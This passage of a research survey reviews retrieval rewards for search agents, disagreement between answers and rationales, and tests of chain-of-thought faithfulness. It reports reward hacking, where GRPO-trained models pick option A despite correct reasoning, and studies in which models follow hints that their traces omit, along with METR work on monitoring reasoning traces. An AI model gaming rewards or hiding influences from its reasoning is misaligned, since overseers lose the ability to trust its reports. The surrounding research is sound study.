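All three rewards helped slightly when given as a bonus for the whole attempt, and helped more when the credit went to the right search. Shuffling the credit removed most of the gain for coverage and all of it for the answer check. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since each condition has only one score, but the shuffled runs are good evidence that it matters which search gets the credit.

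Little of the gain comes from having a signal when every answer is wrong, which was the original hope for rewarding retrieval. F1 with the coverage reward was 52.1 when retrieval was credited only in groups of attempts whose answers scored the same, and 54.0, almost the full improvement, when it was credited only in the other groups. A retrieval reward can't help if all five attempts in a group found the same evidence. In a sample of 768 groups from early training runs, 332 had tied answers, and in only 63 of those did the attempts receive different scores under the stricter coverage reward.

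On 1,200 separate questions, crediting searches for coverage raised the average share of evidence found from 27.5% to 32.0%. The two agents' answers were about equally good at any level of coverage. This resembles the simplest case in the earlier arithmetic, where a system finds the right evidence more often and its accuracy with and without that evidence stays the same. The comparison is approximate because the questions at each coverage level differ between the agents.

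### Why the results differ

The rule for giving the bonus may explain part of the disagreement. Jin and colleagues and *InfoAgent* both gave it only for wrong answers. Under that rule, an agent that has already found the answer has slightly less to gain from reading it correctly, and a right answer gets the same reward whether the agent found evidence or guessed. Huang and colleagues gave the bonus for right and wrong answers alike, and even the simple answer check then gained 1.4 points. They also used different models and training questions, so this isn't a clean comparison.

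*InfoAgent* suggests that its own bonus failed partly because the search that found the evidence received no clear credit. This explanation is consistent with the shuffling experiment. The paper also suggests that the training questions were too easy for the agent to learn anything new from the bonus.

The starting model also matters. IGPO, which relies on the model's own estimate of the right answer's probability, nearly matched Search-R1 with Qwen3-8B but scored 16 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Stronger models may also need less help with searching. *OASES* (2026) rewards searches that improve the eventual answer, and the best weight for this reward on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 0.6 for a 7B model and 0.2 for a 14B model, though every positive weight tested beat zero.

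Retrieval rewards should help most on questions that need several searches, because an answer reward gives little indication of which search went wrong. Huang and colleagues' best method gained 4.8 points on multi-hop questions and about 1.2 on single-step ones. But the agents in these experiments usually searched only two or three times per question, far less than hard web research requires. *InfoAgent* found no benefit on hard research questions, though it gave the retrieval bonus to the whole attempt. Crediting individual searches on questions that need ten or more would better test how much retrieval rewards can improve answers.

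## How often answer and explanation disagree in model outputs

Most of the experiments so far compared average scores. Some researchers instead judge the answer and the rationale in each response, then count how often both are right, only one is right, or neither is. These counts show how often a user would see a right answer with a bad explanation, or the reverse.

### Answers and rationales that improved together

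In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted all four outcomes for models that judge whether images are persuasive. The model receives an image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", then writes a rationale and gives its answer. The right answer is the majority view of human raters.

The researchers called a rationale valid if the image supported its claims and the rationale supported the model's decision. GPT-6 Astra judged the first condition, and GPT-5 judged the second. The researchers tested four small open models before and after fine-tuning each one on about 5,700 rationales from a larger model. The table shows results averaged across the four models.

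| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 32.9% | 58.9% |
| Only the answer right | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Only the rationale valid | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| Both wrong | 21.8% | 5.9% |

Answers and rationales both improved after training, and the share of outputs with both right rose for every model. But the link between a valid rationale and a correct answer was weak. Before training, the models answered correctly 60% of the time when the rationale was valid and 52% when it was not. After training, the figures were 75% and 72%. For three of the four models, valid rationales were about as common among wrong answers as among right ones.

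Most of the gain in answer accuracy also didn't require rationales. With both classes weighted equally, the same models averaged 73.3% accuracy when trained on the labels alone and 74.5% when trained with rationales.

In another test, the researchers edited each image to weaken the evidence that the rationale cited. The model became less confident in its answer in 75.1% of cases before training and 65.7% after. Training had made the rationales more accurate about the images, but had made the answers depend somewhat less on what the rationales cited.

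Lee and colleagues also trained models with a reward for the right answer alone, which did not penalize errors in how the models described an image. One of these models described a box marked with a red cross as a gift box, but still correctly answered that the image was a poor advertisement for preparing for national emergencies.

### The right number and the wrong option

Rewarding a model for its answers can also teach it to ignore correct reasoning. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with GRPO. The right answer was always option A in one version of the training set, while its position varied in the other. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the positions shuffled.

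In one problem, the task is to find how much more juice box C costs than juice box B. A model trained on the first version calculated prices of $11 for C and $9 for B, and a difference of $2. The $2 answer was option D, but the model chose option A, $3.

The training rewarded the right option and the required format, but not the reasoning, so always choosing A earned the full reward. The models also began by answering with a letter alone, then gave the letter before the reasoning, and only later wrote the reasoning first. They could therefore learn to choose A before any reasoning could influence the choice. Once every attempt at a question chose A, all the attempts earned the same reward for the answer, so GRPO provided no signal for the model to start using its calculations. The training also didn't penalise correct arithmetic, which helps explain why it persisted.

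The table shows the share of all test problems in which the reasoning supported the right answer but the model chose a wrong option. A program checked whether the last number in the reasoning was right, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the reasoning separately.

| Model | Program: varied positions → always A | Language model judge: varied positions → always A |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% → 28.6% | 11.4% → 42.7% |
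| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% → 19.3% | 5.7% → 65.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% → 15.6% | 2.2% → 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% → 1.7% | 2.5% → 5.4% |

The two checks gave very different estimates of how common the problem was, especially for the 3B model. The program may miss a correct result when another number follows it, and the judge may be too lenient. But both showed a large increase in the first three models and little change in the largest. After 200 more training steps with varied positions, the judge's figure fell to 0.7% for the 3B model but was still 25.4% for the 1.5B model.

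Real training data would rarely put every right answer in the same position. The experiment shows how training can separate a model's reasoning from its answer, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary models.

### Medical answers

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, gave GPT-4V 207 image questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. The model answered 81.6% correctly, but physicians found a flaw in the rationale for 35.5% of those correct answers. The image description was the part most often flawed, in 27.2% of correct answers. For example, the model counted three CT images in a question that had two.

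In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026) asked GPT-5 to answer 203 questions from an exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons, with a brief reason and one reference for each answer. GPT-5 answered 159 correctly. One reviewer then checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and for 44 randomly chosen correct ones.

| Answer | Reference supports the claim | Reference invented or does not support the claim |
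|---|---|---|
| Right | 37 | 7 |
| Wrong | 22 | 22 |

Singh and Chandrasekhar report that a third of the references were unreliable, based on the 88 they checked. Half of those 88 came with wrong answers, whereas only 22% of the answers on the whole exam were wrong. Reweighting the sample to match the exam's share of right and wrong answers gives an estimate of about 23% unreliable references for the whole exam.

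When GPT-5 answered correctly, its reasoning was much better than its references and fully matched the exam's official explanation in 42 of the 44 cases. A bad reference is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning. Unlike GPT-5, the distilled medical model described earlier made many factual errors in its reasoning even when it chose the right option.

### Right answers and the wrong moment in a video

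In video question answering, the evidence is often the part of the video that shows the answer. In *VideoZeroBench*, Meng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 500 difficult questions about videos averaging 11 minutes. They counted the moment a model located as correct if it overlapped the annotated one for more than 30% of the total time the two covered.

| Who answered | Answer right | Answer and moment right | Answer, moment and place in the frame right |
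|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 14.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| People, on 50 of the questions | 67.6% | 63.5% | 55.8% |

People who answered correctly could nearly always locate the evidence in the video, but models that answered correctly often could not. Because the researchers asked for the answer and the time of the evidence in separate prompts, a wrong time doesn't show that the model guessed the answer. It may have used the right part of the video and then failed to give its time.

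Models seem to answer more accurately when they find the right moments. *Moment-Video* (2026) reports that three models were 12.8 to 15.6 points more accurate on questions for which they located every necessary event. However, they did this for at most 30 of 300 questions, and those questions may have been easier.

Some of these audits don't separate wrong answers by evidence quality, so this comparison groups all wrong answers together. The percentages are shares of all questions, and the GPT-5 figures use the weighted estimate.

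| Answers | What was judged, and how | Both right | Only the answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models on persuasive images, after training | Rationale, by language models | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-4V on medical images | Rationale, by physicians | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-5 on orthopaedics | Reasoning, by one reviewer | 75% | 4% | 22% |
| GPT-5 on orthopaedics | Reference, by the same reviewer | 66% | 12% | 22% |
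| Gemini 3.7 Flash on long videos | Moment, by overlap in time | 14% | 11% | 75% |

The two GPT-5 rows describe the same answers, but one shows three times as many correct answers with poor support as the other. A disagreement rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the evaluators counted as support.

### Why right answers come with poor evidence

Guessing is the simplest cause of disagreement between answer and explanation, and it matters most when there are few possible answers. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways …?*, turned 300 maths problems into true-or-false questions and had people check the models' reasoning. When the right answer was "True", the small model Gemma 7B chose it 98.3% of the time, but its reasoning was right only 57.0% of the time, so at least 41% of its responses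 had a right answer and wrong reasoning. When the right answer was "False", it chose correctly only 10.0% of the time. It seems to have mostly answered "True" regardless of its reasoning. GPT-4o's answer and reasoning scores were within about 3 percentage points of each other for both "True" and "False" questions.

A model may also answer from memory and add a citation afterwards, as Khan and Bhuyan note. A right answer is still right if the model then cites a poor passage. Disconnected reasoning, discussed earlier, can also produce a right answer when some of the evidence is missing.

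Citations can be faulty even when an answer has good support. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separates claims that the sources don't support from supported claims with missing or incomplete citations. The second error misleads a reader who checks the citation, even though the model had suitable evidence. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests models on unsolved biomedical questions, found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise grounded in evidence.

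Some mismatches come from incomplete annotation. In *VideoZeroBench*, 58 of the 500 questions have no annotated moment, and Meng and colleagues count them all as failures when they score the answer and moment together. Gemini answered 124 questions correctly but got both the answer and the moment right for only 71. If it was as accurate on the unannotated questions as on the rest, about 14 of the 53 mismatches were counted only because the question had no annotated moment.

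Valid alternative evidence causes a similar problem. In *EG-VQA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked people to answer questions about videos and describe the events that supported their answers. Under strict marking, people got 56.7% of the answers right but scored only 33.8% on answers and evidence together. Some probably chose unsuitable events, but others may have described a suitable event differently or marked slightly different times. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 32.1% on answers and 6.8% on the joint measure, so strict matching may explain part of its low joint score but probably not most of it.

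### Why wrong answers come with good evidence

A model can have the right evidence and still answer incorrectly. When Meng and colleagues told Gemini 3.7 Flash when and where to look in each video, its accuracy rose from 24.8% to 40.0%, but it still got most questions wrong. Some of those errors must come from misreading what is on the screen or failing to combine pieces of evidence.

*TRACE* (2026) lists several ways well-structured reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. The model may misunderstand the question, start from a false or outdated fact, make an arithmetic mistake in the last step, or pick the wrong option after reasoning correctly. A judge who checks only whether each step follows from the one before would miss a false starting fact.

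The answer format can also make a model's answer disagree with its reasoning. In another of Song and colleagues' tests, the correct number was missing from the options, so the right choice was always "Something else". GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly in 80.0% of cases but chose correctly in only 16.7%. Models often chose the nearest number instead. GPT-4o, a stronger model, chose "Something else" 97.7% of the time.

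In other cases, the answer is reasonable but the marking is too strict. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* reports that the most common type of error was a reasonable answer that was not among the official options. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the language model marking the answers tended to penalise those with more detail than the reference.

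The official answer may be wrong. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer tried to defend every key it flagged. They rejected or questioned 125 keys. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models in the study by two to three points. On 94 questions that every model missed, at least eight models agreed on the same "wrong" answer, and the reviewers faulted the key for 59 of them. This audit relied on a language model, which may make some of the same mistakes as the tested models.

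The persuasion study has a milder version of this problem, because its right answer is a majority opinion. Someone can describe an image accurately, give a sensible reason for finding it persuasive, and still disagree with most raters. This probably explains some of the 19.9% of responses in which only the rationale was valid.

Wrong answers with good reasoning are very rare in some tasks. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal cases, found that only 16 of 6,959 written solutions applied the law soundly but reached the wrong outcome. In a long legal argument, the outcome usually follows from the steps before it. The language model that judged the solutions may also have been less likely to rate reasoning as sound if it led to the wrong outcome.

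### How judging errors change the counts

A judge who wrongly rejects good rationales makes right answers appear to have poor support more often than they do. Let f be the true share of right answers with a bad rationale, a the share of good rationales that the judge rejects, and d the share of bad ones that it rejects. The share of right answers reported to have a bad rationale is then

(1 − f)·a + f·d.

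Lee and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra with the majority vote of three people on whether the image supported a rationale. GPT-6 Astra rejected 33 of the 271 rationales that the majority accepted, so a is about 0.12. It also rejected 20 of the 29 that the majority rejected, so d is about 0.69. Even if every rationale were good, GPT-6 Astra would reject about 12% of them.

In the trained persuasion models, the judge marked the rationale invalid for 20.7% of right answers. Nearly all of the trained models' rationales supported their decisions, so most of these must have failed the check against the image. Solving the equation for f gives a rough corrected figure of about 15%. It is rough because d is based on only 29 rationales and the judge's error rates may differ on the trained models' outputs.

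Random mistakes of this kind also make answers and rationales look less related than they are, which may partly explain why that study found only a small difference in accuracy between responses with valid and invalid rationales.

Other judges are too lenient, which moves flawed responses into the "both right" group. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) found that language models often accept medical reasoning because it is fluent. In *InsightRAG* (2026), an automatic judge and a person disagreed about 4 of 24 citations, and the automatic judge was more lenient each time. In *OpenBioRQ*, two language models checked the same set of citations, and one judged that 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper while the other judged that 10.6% did.

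Expert judges make mistakes too. In Jin and colleagues' GPT-4V study, the physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also found more flaws in the model's rationales. The physicians judged different specialties, so the rationales may have differed in quality, but some of the less accurate physicians may also have missed flaws.

Experts can also disagree with a model on matters of judgement. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a study of kidney disease treatment, reports 52 reasoning defects, of which 33 were factual errors. In the other 19, the model used stricter safety limits than the researchers did, which can be reasonable caution.

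Knowing the right answer can also bias whoever judges the rationale. Singh and Chandrasekhar's reviewer did not know which answers were right when checking the references, whereas the physicians in the GPT-4V study could see the official answers and explanations. Someone who knows an answer is wrong may look harder for a flaw in the rationale, which would make answers and rationales seem more closely related than they are.

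## Changing the explanation and watching the answer

As with citations, a model may write a rationale to fit an answer it reached another way. Researchers can test for this by changing the rationale and checking whether the answer changes, but not by comparing the original rationale with the answer.

Suppose one model works out in its reasoning trace that Andrew Wood sang in Malfunkshun, and another recalls "Malfunkshun" from training and then writes the same trace. If someone edits only the band name in both traces, to "Soundgarden", the first model should now answer "Soundgarden" and the second should still answer "Malfunkshun". *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses this idea to measure how often a model's decision matches its own intermediate work, both before and after an edit to that work. A model that scores well only before the edit looks consistent but doesn't update its decision when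 the work changes.

Researchers use several versions of the test, and each supports a different conclusion.

| What the researcher does | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Removes or shortens the rationale | Something in the missing text affected the answer | The model may not need the text, or may have the same information elsewhere |
| Puts an error in the rationale | The altered statement affected the answer | The model may have ignored the error, or noticed and corrected it |
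| Supplies evidence that contradicts the rationale | The evidence outweighed the rationale | The rationale outweighed the evidence |
| Adds a hint to the question, then looks for it in the rationale | The hint had an effect, so a rationale that omits it is incomplete | The test shows nothing about the rationale |

### A rationale passed to a second model

Some question-answering systems split the work between two model calls. A reasoner reads the evidence and writes an answer with a rationale. A verifier then receives the evidence, answer and rationale, and returns a final answer along with a yes-or-no judgement of whether the evidence supports it. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested what the rationale contributes, using DeepSeek V4 Flash for both calls.

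The experiment used 200 questions from MuSiQue and 100 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The verifier received each question five times, with the same evidence and proposed answer but a different rationale: none, the original, a harmless paraphrase, a version with a key name, date, place or relation swapped, and a version that implied a different answer. A language model wrote the altered rationales. People checked 48 of the corrupted rationales and found 42 valid.

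The first figure in each cell is the percentage of questions on which the final answer changed, compared with the original rationale. The second is the percentage on which the support judgement changed.

| Change to the rationale | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 2.0 / 14.0 | 1.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 4.0 |
| Paraphrased | 1.0 / 4.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 2.0 |
| Key detail swapped | 6.5 / 41.0 | 2.0 / 34.0 | 15.0 / 55.0 |
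| Made to imply another answer | 12.0 / 42.5 | 9.0 / 35.0 | 30.0 / 51.0 |

Corrupted rationales changed the support judgement far more often than they changed the answer. Chance variation can't explain this, because repeating the verifier call with identical input changed only 1.5% of support judgements and 0.75% of answers.

The original rationales barely changed accuracy. Exact match on the three datasets was 52.0%, 68.0% and 77.0% with the rationales, and 51.5%, 69.0% and 78.0% without them.

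Support changed so much partly because Zhang and Wu instructed the verifier to check the rationale. When they asked only whether the answer was supported, corrupted rationales changed 10% to 22% of judgements, and paraphrases changed at most 2.5%.

#### Why the answers survived

The verifier also received the evidence, which often stated the answer directly. In one case, the corrupted rationale changed someone's military branch from the Navy to the Army, but the verifier kept its answer because the evidence still stated it plainly.

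The verifier could also have copied the proposed answer. To check this, Zhang and Wu withheld that answer on the HotpotQA questions. Replacing a detail in the rationale with a false one then changed 13% of answers and 60% of support judgements. Removing the rationale changed about as many answers (14%).

Answers changed most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where many questions compare two things. In those questions, a rationale that implies the wrong answer supports the only alternative to the correct one.

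#### When rejection is an error

In one example, the verifier rejected a right answer because the rationale incorrectly identified Fiorello La Guardia as mayor of Chicago instead of New York. Such a rejection may be appropriate if the system shows users the answer and explanation together, since the verifier shouldn't approve a false statement. But if users want only the answer, the rejection penalises a correct answer.

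The opposite error, misplaced trust, is accepting an invalid rationale. Among the 42 valid corruptions, Zhang and Wu counted 13 penalised correct answers and 16 cases of misplaced trust. In the other 13, the corruption also affected whether the answer was right, or rejection was appropriate. In a separate check, a person who couldn't see the verifier's judgement reviewed ten corrupted outputs it had accepted, and rejected or was unsure about nine.

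Separate judgements make the first error easier to avoid. On HotpotQA questions with a swapped detail, the verifier judged the answer supported in 90% of cases, the rationale accurate in 12%, and the whole output supported in 12%. The single yes-or-no judgement had evidently combined whether the answer was supported with whether the rationale was accurate.

The results also depend on the verifier. Corrupted rationales changed 75% to 77% of support judgements on HotpotQA with a Qwen model, 28% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and only 2% to 8% with a DeepSeek reasoning model. The DeepSeek model may work out support directly from the evidence, in which case giving it a rationale has little effect.

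This experiment shows how one model uses text from another. It doesn't show whether the reasoner used its rationale to reach the answer, because the reasoner had already finished. To test that, researchers have to interfere with a model's own reasoning.

### Editing a model's own reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early set of such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write short reasoning traces for eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut each trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer each time. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

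In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6% and chose a wrong option, so its answer depended on that step.

How much the answer depended on the trace varied greatly between tasks. The last column shows roughly how often shortening the trace changed the answer, averaged over the points where it was cut.

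| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Different answer after shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

On LogiQA, the trace often determined the answer but barely improved accuracy. A model can therefore depend on its reasoning without benefiting from it.

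Lanham and colleagues also replaced traces with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of a trace didn't come just from giving the model more text to process. Paraphrasing the traces left accuracy about the same, which counts against the idea that their exact wording carried hidden information.

#### Models that repair the error

Newer reasoning models, trained to write long traces, often keep their answer because they notice the mistake inserted into the trace. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the traces of nine open models at five points and let each model continue. The edits included false facts, wrong steps, random characters and unrelated text from Wikipedia. In most conditions, the models nearly always recovered and answered correctly.

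In one case, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by nine. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem statement. Its answer didn't change, but it had clearly processed the edited text. Recovering from a false fact also made traces 11% to 66% longer in eight of the nine models.

Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, even though it preserved the meaning. It removed expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style and checked their work less. Lanham and colleagues had found no such effect with an older model and much shorter traces.

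The size of the edit also affects how often the answer changes. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) reports that corrupting a model's claims about a molecule's chemical groups made 7% of its right answers wrong, compared with 2.3% when researchers only substituted synonyms. Swapping the entire trace changed about 30%. The answers depended much more on the trace as a whole than on the specific claims a chemist might check.

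#### Testing only the right answers

The last two studies started with questions that the models had answered correctly. This is a sensible way to test whether an edit causes an error, but it can distort estimates of how faithful a model is in general. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured this distortion using arithmetic problems whose answers a program could recalculate after an edit. A response counted as faithful if the model's answer changed appropriately.

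Suppose a model originally solves 80 of 100 problems. After the edits, it responds appropriately on 72 of those 80 and on 8 of the other 20. Its rate is 80% overall but 90% among the problems it had solved. In general,

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where A is 1 for an appropriate response to the edit, C is 1 for an originally right answer, and Cov is their covariance. Here the covariance is 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.08, and dividing by 0.80 gives the 10-point gap. For GLM-5.3, the measured gap was 7.4 points over 1,000 problems. Differences in difficulty probably explain part of it.

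### When the trace contradicts the evidence

Removing a trace shows whether it helps, but not whether the model would follow it when it contradicts the evidence. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested both on the same questions. In one example, they changed Jimmy Fallon's birthplace in a passage, and a model wrote a trace based on the edited passage. They then supplied the original passage and asked for a final answer.

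They asked the model for an answer in two ways. In the first, the model received the passage followed by the trace as its own thinking, and answered immediately. In the second, they sent a new request containing the trace as ordinary text, followed by the passage. These are the HotpotQA results, with the first method before the second in each cell.

| Model | Accuracy lost by removing the trace, when it agreed with the passage | Followed the current passage in a conflict |
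|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 / 4.7 points | 24.0% / 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 / 8.3 points | 13.6% / 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 / 3.7 points | 14.1% / 60.1% |

Removing the traces suggested that the models relied on them to a similar extent under both methods, but the models behaved very differently under the two methods when the trace and the passage conflicted. For Gemma and Qwen, most of that difference came from whether the trace or the passage was last in the input. How closely an answer follows evidence therefore depends partly on how a developer orders the text.

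A model may also use only the conclusion of its trace. For two Qwen3 models, keeping just the last line of the trace kept accuracy within 2 points of what it was with the full trace. The earlier steps may have helped the model write that line, but the model could largely be copying its final answer from it. So even if removing a trace changes many answers, that doesn't show that any particular step mattered.

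Better evidence helped Qwen3-8B more when it was provided before the model started reasoning. With the full set of passages during both reasoning and answering, the model answered 35.0% of MuSiQue questions correctly. Limiting the passages to the annotated evidence after it had written its reasoning trace raised accuracy to 39.5%, while doing so before it started reasoning raised accuracy to 47.0%.

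Telling Qwen3-14B to check its outdated trace against the passage did not fix the problem. It followed the trace in 72.2% of HotpotQA conflicts without that instruction and in 73.6% with it. When Li and colleagues had it reason again from the current passage, it followed the passage in 86.6% of conflicts.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

A trace can also be misleading because of what it omits. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put biasing features into prompts, such as worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. Models shifted towards the answer the pattern suggested, but their traces gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

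Yanda Chen and colleagues applied a similar test to reasoning models in 2025. They added hints that pointed to an answer, then looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's choice. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young extended the test to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions, using hints that each pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a statement that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times, and a judge model classified 69.7% of those traces as acknowledging the hint's influence. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, and 35.5% for the one about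 an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second method, which first searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with the judge and 97.3% with the second method. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor's view, while the judge counted only cases where the reasoning depended on it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier rate, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different model version and a looser standard all contributed.

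A rough keyword count also found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, someone who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

A trace that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but the model may still have used the steps it did write. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this distinction and argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

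### When a model needs the written steps

Most hints in these experiments state the answer outright, so a model can use them without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models hard maths problems along with clues that took some work to turn into answers. One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

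The researchers used problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue, so a right answer with the clue almost certainly meant the model had used it. They examined 21,272 responses in which the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. The model plausibly left out both its main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them.

This standard is more lenient than the one in the hint studies. A trace passes if it works through the clue's calculation, even if the model claims the numbers came from a dream. Under the stricter rule that the model must admit to using the clue, METR found that traces were unreliable even for complex clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them otherwise.

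An incomplete trace can still show what a model did. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, trace and answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of clue use and correctly identified 96.2% of the responses that didn't use one. It detected about 99% of clue use even when the clues were simple, though the traces often didn't mention those clues.

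False alarms would matter more in practice, where the behaviour might be rare. If 10 of 10,000 responses used a clue, a detector with these rates would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 380 others.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that the link between need and visibility holds across eleven models. Lanham and colleagues had found a related pattern in 2023. On seven of their eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, models depended less on their traces when the models were larger or the sums were easier.

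A trace is therefore most useful as a record of reasoning when the model needs to write the trace to get the answer. A developer can check this by asking the model for the answer alone, but has to repeat the check for each new model, because a stronger one may no longer need the written steps.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that even a trace that reflects what a model relied on can be wrong. Puduppully and colleagues, who trained small models on scrambled and mismatched traces, also caution that an invalid trace doesn't prove the model did no useful reasoning internally. A trace that passes these tests can stand in for some of the information behind an answer, but someone still has to check that information against the evidence.

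## Whether the scores predict what helps people

One purpose of an explanation is to help a person decide whether to believe an answer. Comparing explanations by their evidence scores assumes that an explanation that more closely matches the sentences an annotator chose is also more useful to that person.

Schuff and colleagues give an example where that assumption fails. A HotpotQA question asks for the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. The model correctly answers 900,000 km², so its answer F1 is 1. The annotated evidence is two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and one giving the desert's area. The model lists the sentence about Ghanzi's location and an irrelevant one about the town's size. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so evidence F1 is 0.5. But the only sentence that contains the answer is missing, so a reader can't check the answer against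 the listed evidence.

Schuff and colleagues found two faults of this kind in the outputs of early HotpotQA models. A "silent fact" is one that the model uses but doesn't show, like the desert's area here. An "unused fact" is one that the model shows but that is irrelevant to the answer, like the size of Ghanzi. F1 doesn't measure how harmful an omission is. If the model had shown the desert's area and left out the town's location, its evidence F1 would still be 0.5, but the reader would have seen where the number in the answer came from.

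### Two scores for coupling

Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores for coupling, which is how much a model's answer depends on the rationale it presents. Neither score uses annotations, so both also work on wrong answers.

To compute the fact-removal score, a program deletes up to four of the sentences the model listed as evidence, starting with the one the model rated most relevant, and runs the model again. The share of answers that change is c_rel. The program then does the same with sentences the model didn't list, which gives c_irr.

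fact-removal score = c_rel / (1 + c_irr)

The existing model used as the starting point changed 77.06% of its answers after the program deleted listed sentences and 16.39% after it deleted unlisted ones. Its score is 0.7706 / (1 + 0.1639), or about 0.66. The penalty for relying on unlisted sentences is mild, since a model that changed every answer after either kind of deletion would still score 0.5.

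The answer-location score checks whether the answer appears in the listed sentences. If A is the number of answers, I the number inside the listed sentences and O the number outside them, then

answer-location score = I / (A + O).

For every 100 answers from the existing model, 67.48 were inside and 11.55 outside, which gives 67.48 / 111.55, or about 0.60. The two groups don't add up to 100 partly because some answers come from article titles, which never count as evidence.

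### A test with 40 people

To test whether closer coupling helps people, Schuff and colleagues showed 40 participants 25 HotpotQA questions each, with answers and evidence. Each participant saw answers and evidence from one of four sources: the existing model, the existing model trained with the coupling penalty, Select & Forget (which answers only from the sentences it selects), or the annotations. Participants judged whether each answer was right.

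| | Existing model | Select & Forget | Existing model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint F1 | 52.51 | 50.71 | 49.66 |
| Fact-removal score | 66.20 | 75.54 | 73.32 |
| Answer-location score | 60.49 | 70.60 | 67.92 |
| Correct judgements, compared with the existing model | – | +9.17% | +10.79% |
| Wrong answers accepted, compared with the existing model | – | −9.25% | −6.43% |
| How far people overestimated the model's accuracy | 2.93% | −6.40% | 0.87% |

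People judged answers more accurately with the two more closely coupled models, even though those models had lower joint F1. People also accepted fewer wrong answers with them. For Select & Forget, this may partly reflect general suspicion, since people underestimated its accuracy.

The study is small, with about ten people per condition, and the models are now old. Each model also made its own mistakes on the 25 questions, and some may have been easier to spot than others.

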